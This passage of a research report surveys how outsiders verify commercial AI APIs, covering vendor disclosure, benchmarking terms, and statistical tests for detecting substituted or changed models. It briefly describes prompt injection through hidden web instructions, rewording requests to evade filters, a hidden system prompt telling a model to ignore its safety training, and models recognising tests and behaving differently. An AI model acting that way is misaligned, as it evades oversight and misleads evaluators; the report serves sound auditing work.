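Vendors' promises about snapshots still in service are also limited. Four of the six firms offer fixed versions, but only Anthropic promises without qualification that the model itself will stay the same, and that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

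Vendors tend to publish the date when they replace a model, but not when they change how they serve it. Google recorded in its changelog on October 8, 2026, that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a tester can separate results from before and after that date. OpenAI's remark about its infrastructure includes no date that a tester could use this way. One exception is Anthropic's return of Claude Fable 5 to service on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter and unchanged weights.

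### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average score was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2025 edition was still the latest when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*.

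The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators, making several stricter, and companies cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The team had to collect the information itself for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

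Companies disclose less about what happens after a model's release than about most other areas. In this area, the index mainly covers how people use the models and with what effects. A tester would need that information to estimate a failure rate for all users from results on a set of prompts. Companies publish many evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. OpenAI, Google and four others earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and components.

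The index and the scorecard rank some companies differently. Anthropic meets nearly every index indicator that OpenAI meets, plus others, but OpenAI is three points ahead on the scorecard. The two measure different things, since the index gives much of its weight to training data and computing resources. A company's overall reputation for transparency is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a tester can trace its updates.

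### Terms of service

Testers can fill some of these gaps with their own measurements if the vendor's terms allow it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine vendors have terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) could plausibly extend their clauses about competing products to benchmarking.

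The figure of six combines two different restrictions. Cohere's clause covers a university group that publishes refusal rates. It is much less clear that a clause about competing products would cover the group, since it isn't building one. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, and that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic. Facchini sent 248,400 requests to models from five vendors and describes this as use under the vendors' published terms.

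An unclear clause can still discourage a researcher who depends on an account for other work from publishing an unfavourable result, and nobody will hear of the decision. Disclosure doesn't make up for this, because the four vendors with the most points on the scorecard all have restrictive terms. Together AI, the only host in the sample that discloses the numerical precision of its models, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

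*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments to people who do safety research in good faith and in the public interest. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against these researchers, and under a technical one, it would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical commitment is important because a company can end a study by suspending an account, without going to court.

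These would be voluntary promises, and the companies most worried about criticism have the least reason to make them. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create the safe harbour instead. It would cover good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. Researchers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the vendor within a fixed period.

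If researchers had to notify the vendor before a test, the vendor could route their requests to its best configuration. Notifying the vendor after the last request but before publication would prevent this and still give it time to point out errors.

### Access for regulators and invited evaluators

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers under the European Union's AI Act over providers of general-purpose models, and it doesn't need their permission. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

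With API access alone, the Commission could confirm a rise in refusals but, like any other tester, could not tell whether new weights or a new routing rule caused it. Its power to demand information is more useful here, because it could ask for the routing rules and the dates they changed. Journalists and academics have no such power, and would benefit only if the Commission published what it learned.

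The Act is also vague about what vendors must report without being asked. Abraham and Bucknall note that European rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them in terms of behaviour. The Commission's guidelines set a threshold for modifications, but it is an amount of computing power and applies mainly to further training. A new filter or system prompt may need almost no computing power. Facchini adds that the Act appears to set no notice period for changes to a model on which another company has built a high-risk system. That company must monitor its system for as long as it is in use, but the vendor decides when the underlying model changes.

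Some vendors have offered access voluntarily. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could in principle compare the company's routing rules and filters with its public documentation. Whether this helps outsiders depends on what the company lets evaluators see and whether they can publish findings it dislikes.

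### Why vendors withhold their rules

Vendors have some good reasons for keeping deployment policies private. For example, someone who knows exactly which phrases trigger a filter can reword a harmful request until it passes. Researchers with no product to protect also take this risk seriously. Patsakis and colleagues, who studied leaked system prompts, reported totals for each vendor rather than publishing individual instructions that might help people evade safeguards.

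Publishing prompts also raises a security concern. An assistant that browses the web may encounter a page with hidden instructions meant to take control of it. Patsakis and colleagues found that the prompts for Anthropic's and Perplexity's browser assistants list patterns that such attacks follow. An attacker who reads the list can try a pattern that isn't on it. But secrecy is weak protection when collections of leaked prompts are already public. Attackers can test whether a leaked prompt helps them, while researchers who want to cite it can't confirm that it is genuine.

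Vendors may also regard their instructions as trade secrets. The leaked prompts suggest that such text is valuable to other companies. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, also appear in the prompt for another assistant, Cline, and the sentences defining each assistant's identity differ only in the name. The overlap indicates a shared source, but it does not show who copied from whom or whether anyone objected.

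Patsakis and colleagues found that successive versions of a system prompt can differ by thousands of words. If every edit required new safety tests, a vendor would have to pay for constant testing or edit less often. Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to resist disclosure duties because of this expense, and because the duties would expose them to more audits and leave them less free to make changes quietly.

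Their own proposal is meant to limit the burden by making a vendor's duties depend on what changed. A vendor would have to repeat its full evaluation only after a large shift in capabilities, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or the appearance of a new dangerous capability. For smaller measurable shifts in behaviour, it would have to update the documentation. It would also have to log any change to a component such as a filter, routing rule or system prompt within a fixed period, whatever the effect on behaviour.

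The log seems the most useful part for outside testers, and most of the reasons for secrecy apply to it only weakly. A competitor could copy almost nothing from an entry such as "safety filter changed, September 12", and an attacker couldn't learn from it how to get past the filter. Attackers would learn when to start probing again, which is a real but modest risk. Testers would learn when to repeat their measurements and which component to suspect, though they would still depend on the vendor to keep the log honestly.

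The evaluation duty is easier to game, because a vendor that knows which prompts count towards the threshold can keep the answers to those prompts stable while other behaviour changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but they accept that this would only reduce the problem.

### Why a published prompt is not enough

Suppose a vendor published its complete system prompt, which told the model to answer factual questions about vaccines. Readers would know the instruction but not how often the model follows it. One set of weights might follow it almost every time, while another might still refuse one question in eight. In the mixture formula, the prompt reveals $s_k$, but someone still has to measure $P_k$, the probability of each response under those instructions. Publishing a complete set of routing rules would not change that.

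Partial publication can also mislead. Patsakis and colleagues compared five pairs of published and leaked Claude prompts. Safety policy made up an average of 34.5% of the classified words in the published versions but only 8.9% in the leaked ones. Their classifier agreed with the reference labels on only 35 of 48 test passages, but the difference is large. If the leaks are genuine, a reader of the published prompts would overestimate how much of the full prompts concerns safety, even if Anthropic reproduced every published sentence accurately.

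Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the inner workings of models in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They reject the view that society should approve AI for uses such as medicine or credit only once researchers can explain how a model reaches its answers. They cite a clinical study in which a model's internal representations detected hazards better than its output reflected them, by 53 percentage points. The model had the information but often did not use it in what it wrote. An instruction in a system prompt is a different kind of evidence, but it too can be present without having the intended effect.

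They would instead approve each use separately, and only if it had a defined field of use, outputs that others can check, monitoring after release, a responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing approval. They model this on the licensing of surgeons, who have to pass examinations and answer for their results but don't have to explain how their own thinking works.

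This argument is persuasive about whether to permit a use, but disclosure is still needed to explain why a service changed. A hospital that notices more refusals can suspend the service without knowing the reason. To prevent a recurrence, though, it needs to know whether to pin a snapshot, switch hosts or complain about a filter, and it can't learn that from monitoring alone.

One weakness of testing is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, even if the vendor treats the tester like any other customer. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92.

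Measurement can reveal things that vendors' documents leave out. Facchini repeated an audit of GPT-4.1 after a year, using the same dated identifier and identical prompts, and found that the overall pattern of bias had changed. OpenAI's general warning about infrastructure is consistent with that result, but none of the documents Facchini examined records a change to the service during that year.

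## Tests for a changed or substituted model

Facchini could compare GPT-4.1's answers only with its earlier ones, because OpenAI does not release the model's weights. Testers of open-weight models such as Meta's Llama can download the weights, run them on their own machines as a reference model, and compare a vendor's answers with answers they know to be genuine.

Researchers also use reference models to measure how well such tests work. To measure a test's power, they replace the genuine model with a known substitute, such as a quantized copy, and count how often the test detects it. They then compare the genuine model with itself and count the false alarms. Outsiders can't do this on a commercial service because they don't know when the vendor has substituted a model. Known error rates therefore come from controlled experiments, and testers have to assume that they apply to the services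 they test.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of responses to the same prompts, one from the reference model and one from the service. They measure the similarity of two responses by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then take the average similarity between pairs of reference responses ($\bar{k}_{RR}$), between pairs of service responses ($\bar{k}_{SS}$), and between reference and service responses ($\bar{k}_{RS}$), and combine the three into a distance:

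$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RS}$$

Statisticians call the similarity measure a kernel and the distance, D, the maximum mean discrepancy. If the service runs the reference model, its responses are as similar to the reference responses as the reference responses are to one another, and D is close to zero.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt twice, with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers it with "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". If each word is a token, the two reference responses match in two positions, and so do the two service responses. The four mixed pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

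A permutation test shows whether a distance of 2 is unusually large. The tester pools the responses, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance. If both sides run the same model, the original grouping is as likely as any other to have the largest distance. Four responses can form two pairs in only three ways, and the other two ways both give −1 (the estimate can fall below zero). The original grouping has the largest distance, but that would happen by chance a third of the time. With hundreds of responses, there are enough possible groupings to distinguish a real difference from chance.

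In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked five models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. They compared the originals with copies at lower numerical precision and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. With an average of ten responses per prompt from both the original and the substitute, the median power (the chance of detecting a substitute) was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Power was much lower for 16-bit copies of the 32-bit originals, but few testers would need to detect these because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision for running the models.

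The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. After one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester therefore does not need to know which subject the new training covered.

Replacing a model with an unrelated one was the easiest substitution to detect. Among 13 models, the test had 100% power for every pair except some within the Llama family. Its power was 75% for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, so it would miss a substitution between them one time in four. A vendor that wanted to save money would have good reason to make this substitution.

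In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models across nine vendors. An endpoint failed only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference model. Eleven failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so journalists and small research groups that can run the reference model could afford to repeat it.

All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test. Responses from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity may still have served the same model with different sampling settings, which could explain why its responses to the same prompt varied less than the reference responses. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test although it had disclosed that it used quantization. If the disclosure applied to the endpoints in the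 study, the test failed to detect the quantization.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Model equality testing sends the same prompts repeatedly, which could let a vendor recognise the test queries and answer them differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The test sends the same prompt to the reference model many times and ranks the service's response among the reference responses.

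They order the responses by a score that measures how unlikely each response's tokens are under the reference model. A token has rank 1 if it was the reference model's most probable choice at that position, rank 2 if the second most probable, and so on. A response's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks. For example, a response whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or 0.46.

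If m is the number of reference responses to a prompt, the position of the service's response among them is

$$r = \frac{(\text{number of lower reference scores}) + U \times (\text{number of equal reference scores})}{m}$$

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose that four reference responses score 0.20, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.90, and the service's response scores 0.46. One reference score is lower and two are equal. If U happens to be 0.3, then r = (1 + 0.3 × 2)/4 = 0.40.

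When the service runs the reference model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the values of r from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often picks tokens the reference model considers unlikely will produce too many values near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. It sorts the n values from lowest to highest, so that $r_{(i)}$ is the i-th lowest, and compares each with an evenly spaced value $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$:

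$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_{(i)} - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For five prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.45. If the service's values are 0.10, 0.35, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, the statistic is 0.03, which is no reason for suspicion. If they are 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the statistic is 0.79, and the tester would conclude that the service differs from the reference model.

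Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and compared each service response with 100 reference responses. For model equality testing, they also used 100 service responses, ten for each of ten prompts. They varied the share of responses that came from the substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over this range. A test that did no better than chance would have an average power of about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

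| What the service ran | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| 8-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 8-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Genuine Mistral or Gemma with a hidden system prompt | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

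The rank-based test did no better than chance at detecting 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. Both tests were best at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training. The weights in that experiment were genuine, so a tester who took a positive result as proof of substituted weights would have been wrong.

The rank-based test also had higher power than model equality testing to detect fine-tuning and complete replacement by another model. When a model was fine-tuned on 500 examples, the test detected the change within the first training pass through them.

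When the genuine model ran on a different type of graphics processor, the rank-based test gave a false alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and model equality testing in 8% to 14%, compared with the nominal 5%. A tester rarely knows which processors a vendor uses, so a single result just past the threshold is weak evidence of a changed or substituted model.

Zhu and colleagues then tested four commercial endpoints. For Llama 3.2 3B at two vendors, Nebius and Novita, both tests detected a difference from the reference model in at least 94% of trials. For Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, model equality testing detected a difference in every trial, but the rank-based test did so in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response, which moved every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, model equality testing detected a difference in 21% of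 trials.

### When text is not enough

Gao and colleagues reported that model equality testing had high power against 8-bit copies, but Cai and colleagues got worse results. When 8-bit copies completely replaced smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. Power was higher with larger models, but not when only a fifth of the responses came from the copy. It is unclear why the results differ, but testers should measure power with their own model, prompts and sample size before they take a pass as reassurance.

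Cai and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each version of a model, but it distinguished quantized copies from the originals with only 49% to 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from one series with about 80%.

Asking a service which model it runs is also unreliable. The models that Cai and colleagues asked could often name their family or developer, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling them that they were Llama usually changed their answers.

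Benchmarks may miss a substitution because a quantized copy may score as well as the original. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the copy scored higher. A customer who uses the copy for similar tasks might not be worse off, even though the vendor did not deliver the model it advertised.

Even with the temperature set to zero, a service's text may differ from the reference model's when the vendor has not changed the model, so a mismatch is not proof of substitution. Cai and colleagues compared the texts using 100 prompts and two models at several vendors, and found no exact matches. Numerical differences between servers are a likely reason. The probabilities that a model gives to its tokens are more informative than the text, but they also vary with software and hardware, and many vendors do not return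 them.

### Comparing a service with its own past

With a closed model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude, outsiders can compare the service only with its own earlier responses or with another endpoint advertised as offering the same model. A comparison with earlier responses can show that the service changed, but not whether the vendor was serving the advertised model at the start.

This comparison requires repeated measurements, so cost matters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduced the prompt to the letter "x" and the response to a single token. The researchers recorded the log probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over several requests and used a permutation test to compare the averages at two times.

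In controlled experiments, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But the method works only if the vendor returns token probabilities. On OpenRouter, which offers many vendors' models through one API, only 23% of reachable endpoints returned them.

They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found, for example, 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Nobody outside the vendors knows how many of these were false alarms or how many real changes the method missed.

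*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for probabilities by choosing prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the tie is exact, each token appears half the time. If an update then raises one token's score by 0.01, the softmax formula gives that token a probability of 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and a tester would need a very large number of responses to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its probability is 99.995%, so a few responses are enough to reveal the change. With an ordinary prompt, where one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature makes the change harder to detect because the model produces the same token before and after the update.

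To find prompts whose most likely first tokens are tied, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one first token. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small variations between runs make them common enough to use. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints.

They collect 50 responses to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and three responses to each at every later check. Three responses to one prompt are weak evidence, because when two tokens are exactly tied, all three responses will give the same token a quarter of the time. Using five prompts makes this much less of a problem.

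They compared the methods by the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A year of hourly monitoring with their method cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices and reached 0.9. The cheapest version of model equality testing that came close cost $67 and reached 0.88.

In one trial, researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. They counted a change only if the responses had been stable for at least four days before it and remained different for at least four days after it. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of the eight, showing that on January 29 the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. In two other cases, different vendors may have similarly replaced a DeepSeek model, but the researchers could not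 confirm this.

The method fails if the tester cannot see the first token the model produces. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, hides the reasoning of two open-weight OpenAI models, so the first token the tester sees is not the first one the model produced. Many reasoning models now hide part of their output this way. A service that does not allow a temperature near zero poses a similar problem.

### Comparing a service with the official one

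Customers who buy access to a closed model from a reseller can compare its responses with those from the official API. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes GateScope, a tool for making this comparison. GateScope sends the model 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, with instructions to return its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. It records features of each response, such as whether the answer is correct and the number and length of the reasoning steps. A separate classifier for each model then tests whether these features resemble that model's.

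Lin and colleagues first tested the classifiers on the official APIs of 24 models, assuming the vendors' model names were correct. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.968. The classifiers did not mistake any of five models absent from the training data for one of the 24. This is good evidence that the classifiers can distinguish models on official APIs, but it does not show how they would classify a genuine model to which a reseller had added its own system prompt.

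They then tested ten commercial gateways, collecting 275 responses per model from each. For GPT-4o, the classifier recognised 98% of responses from the official API, but between 47% and 95% of those from the gateways. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, one matched the official rate of 97% and three were below 50%, the lowest at 13%. These percentages are not the shares of requests that reached GPT-5, because a gateway that sent every request to the genuine model but altered the prompt might also get a low figure.

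GateScope also reports that one gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices and its own token counts implied. A customer can verify this without knowing which model answered. In a memory test with GPT-4o-mini, the same gateway did better than the official API. It recalled earlier details in four of five conversations at each of the last two checks, compared with one and then two for the official API. The gateway may have used another model or handled long conversations differently.

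*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines shadow APIs, its term for unofficial services that resell closed models in places where the official vendor does not offer them. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a test that compares a service's responses with those characteristic of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official API. At all three services, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of questions on a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API.

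A gap of that size matters to anyone who relied on the answers, whatever caused it. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only when the responses match a particular other model, and they say that even a match does not prove which model answered. A service that passes the test can still change its model afterward. The researchers did not contact the services during the study because a warning might have changed what the services did.

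The comparison also assumes that the model behind the official API stays the same during testing. If the vendor updates it between the two sets of measurements, an honest reseller may appear to have changed the model. Testers should therefore query both services during the same period, ideally alternating between them. They should also use the same prompts and settings, although a reseller may ignore the settings without saying so.

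### What a detected difference means

All of these tests can show that two sets of responses probably came from different distributions. In the mixture formula, new weights, a revised system prompt or a different routing rule can each produce such a difference. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate these causes, because any of them could break a customer's program or prevent a researcher from repeating an experiment. Detecting a difference is enough for a customer deciding whether to retest a program, but not for a journalist who wants to accuse a vendor of selling a cheaper model under a false name.

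The size of a statistical difference also doesn't reliably measure its importance. Gao and colleagues compared their measure of the distance between endpoints with differences in accuracy on programming tasks, and found that distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. For instance, two endpoints that usually fail the tasks can be equally inaccurate but far apart because they write different faulty code. The problem is extreme for the most sensitive methods, which can detect a change of one token on a meaningless prompt. A tester who worries about refusals still has to measure refusals before and after the change.

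### Content hashes and attestation

Vendors could give outsiders better evidence about closed models without publishing the weights, for example by identifying each version with a content hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one number in the file produces a different string, and finding two different files with the same string is practically impossible.

Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a hash and keeps older versions available through its API. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies they examined. They argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one.

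This seems slightly too strong for someone who can only send requests. A hash lets anyone with both files confirm that they are identical, but the customer never sees the file that Replicate runs and has to trust the company to run the matching version. The hash is still much better than an alias, because Replicate cannot serve a new file under the old hash without making a false statement. But the hash covers only the files from which the company computed it, so a filter or routing rule elsewhere in the service could change without affecting it.

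Hardware attestation lets users check what software and model a vendor is running. The vendor loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the software and data loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. A user's program checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. If the hashes match, the user has evidence that the service is running the expected software and weights.

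Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 processor. The protected service produced about 15% fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time, but less than 3% fewer when handling 64 at once. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and by 16% with 64. Since a busy commercial service handles many requests at once, the loss of output seems acceptable.

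Purely mathematical proofs of a computation would not require trust in the hardware manufacturer, but they were far slower in the work that Gao and colleagues cite, where proving one prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes.

The main obstacle to attestation is adoption, because the vendor has to offer it and somebody has to publish an expected hash that users have reason to trust. Anyone can compute the hash of an open model's weights, and an evaluator with access to a closed model's weights could record their hash along with the test results. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-5 and offered attestation, an auditor could have connected the safety scores in its system card to the weights that produced a particular API response. Users would also need to inspect the software that runs the model, or trust someone who has, because a program with a valid hash can still contain an undisclosed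 rule.

Attestation covers only what the vendor puts inside the protected environment and includes in the hash. If the system prompt, filters and routing rules are outside, the vendor can change them while the attestation stays valid. A router could even send some requests to a different model, although users would notice this if they checked every response for a valid attestation. In the example of refusals rising between August and October, matching attestations for all the responses would rule out new weights, but they would not show which other part of the service caused the increase.

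## Repeated measurements of commercial services

Until vendors offer attestation for closed models, outsiders who want to know whether a service has changed mostly have to resend the same prompts and compare the answers. The best-known early attempt dates from 2023, and the argument over it showed how easily people can misread a real change.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers sent the same prompts to both snapshots through the API at a temperature of 0.1. In one task, the model had to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 638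 characters to 4, and it labeled 98.7% of the numbers as not prime.

In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it is very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse, though some users took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less useful.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) objects that readers confused behaviour with capability. A model has a capability if some prompt can bring it out, whereas its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, even if neither could tell whether a number is prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed prime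 and the June version almost always guessed composite.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the 84.0% comes from this balanced set. That score is well above chance, but a program that checked only the last digit could match it. The composites were drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all the rest prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. The score doesn't prove that the March version used a shortcut, but it also doesn't show that the model could find larger divisors. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, it correctly rejected 16450 because it is even, but wrongly stated that 4323 is not divisible by 3.

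The programming results have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 problems and submitted their unedited answers to an automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 had therefore become better at solving these problems, even though it had become worse at returning only code.

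The objection does not cast doubt on the changes in behaviour. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. It directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. Chen and colleagues thought a stronger safety layer was the likely reason, but retraining could have had the same effect. GPT-3.5 kept answering the survey, but gave a different opinion on 27% of the questions in June. Running the March snapshot twice changed only 2.8% of its opinions, and running the June snapshot twice changed 7.0%, so random variation is unlikely to explain the 27%.

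Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can break a product built on the API, even if a slightly different prompt would restore the old capability. But the study compared two versions that OpenAI offered side by side under separate names. To learn whether a service stays the same under one name, a tester has to measure the same snapshot on two dates.

### One GPT-4.1 snapshot after a year

Facchini did this with a simulated investment decision. Each prompt contained a startup pitch, the founder's name and the founder's university, and the model decided whether to invest and how many euros. The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. The six universities were an elite and a less prestigious one from each of three countries, with Harvard and the University of Utah representing the United States. Combining the names and universities gave 216 founder profiles. Facchini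 sent each one 25 times, so a run took 5,400 requests.

Facchini made 248,400 requests in waves on September 14, 2025; September 14, 2026; and October 18 and 19, 2026. Of the four models in the first wave, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name for the second. The stored prompt files from the two September waves are byte-for-byte identical, so an accidental edit to the prompt cannot explain a difference between their results.

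In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of 16,950 euros more than the others. Facchini reports such gaps as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the amounts:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{elite}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

With a standard deviation of about 36,000 euros, d was 0.47. A year later the gap was 12,966 euros and d was 0.37, about four fifths of its earlier size. The table gives this and some of the other effects, with 95% confidence intervals for the two September waves:

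| Effect on the amount (d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 (0.42 to 0.52) | 0.37 (0.32 to 0.42) | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.22) | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.28) | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.38) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 (−0.30 to −0.18) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.03) | −0.03 |
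| British university, compared with US | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.08) | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) | −0.05 |

The elite premium fell by 0.10, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.17. These intervals are calculated as if every answer were a separate observation, but many answers concern the same founder name. After a correction for testing nine effects at once, the p-value for the fall is 0.029 if each answer counts as one observation and 0.585 if each name does. The fall is reasonably well established for these 36 names, but the study is weak evidence that it would appear with other names. The evidence that the French premium disappeared has the same weakness, since it rests on only six French names.

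The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is stronger. Facchini tested all nine effects together, with the name as the unit of analysis, and found a p-value of 0.005. If an auditor had certified GPT-4.1's pattern of bias in September 2025, the certified pattern would no longer have matched the one produced under the same identifier a year later.

Between the September and October runs, five weeks apart, the elite premium moved by about 0.01, roughly a tenth of its change over the year. That ratio is unreliable because it depends on a single repeat, which happened to be very close to the September figure. The premium for female founders moved about as much in those five weeks as it had over the year, so its yearly change may be ordinary variation.

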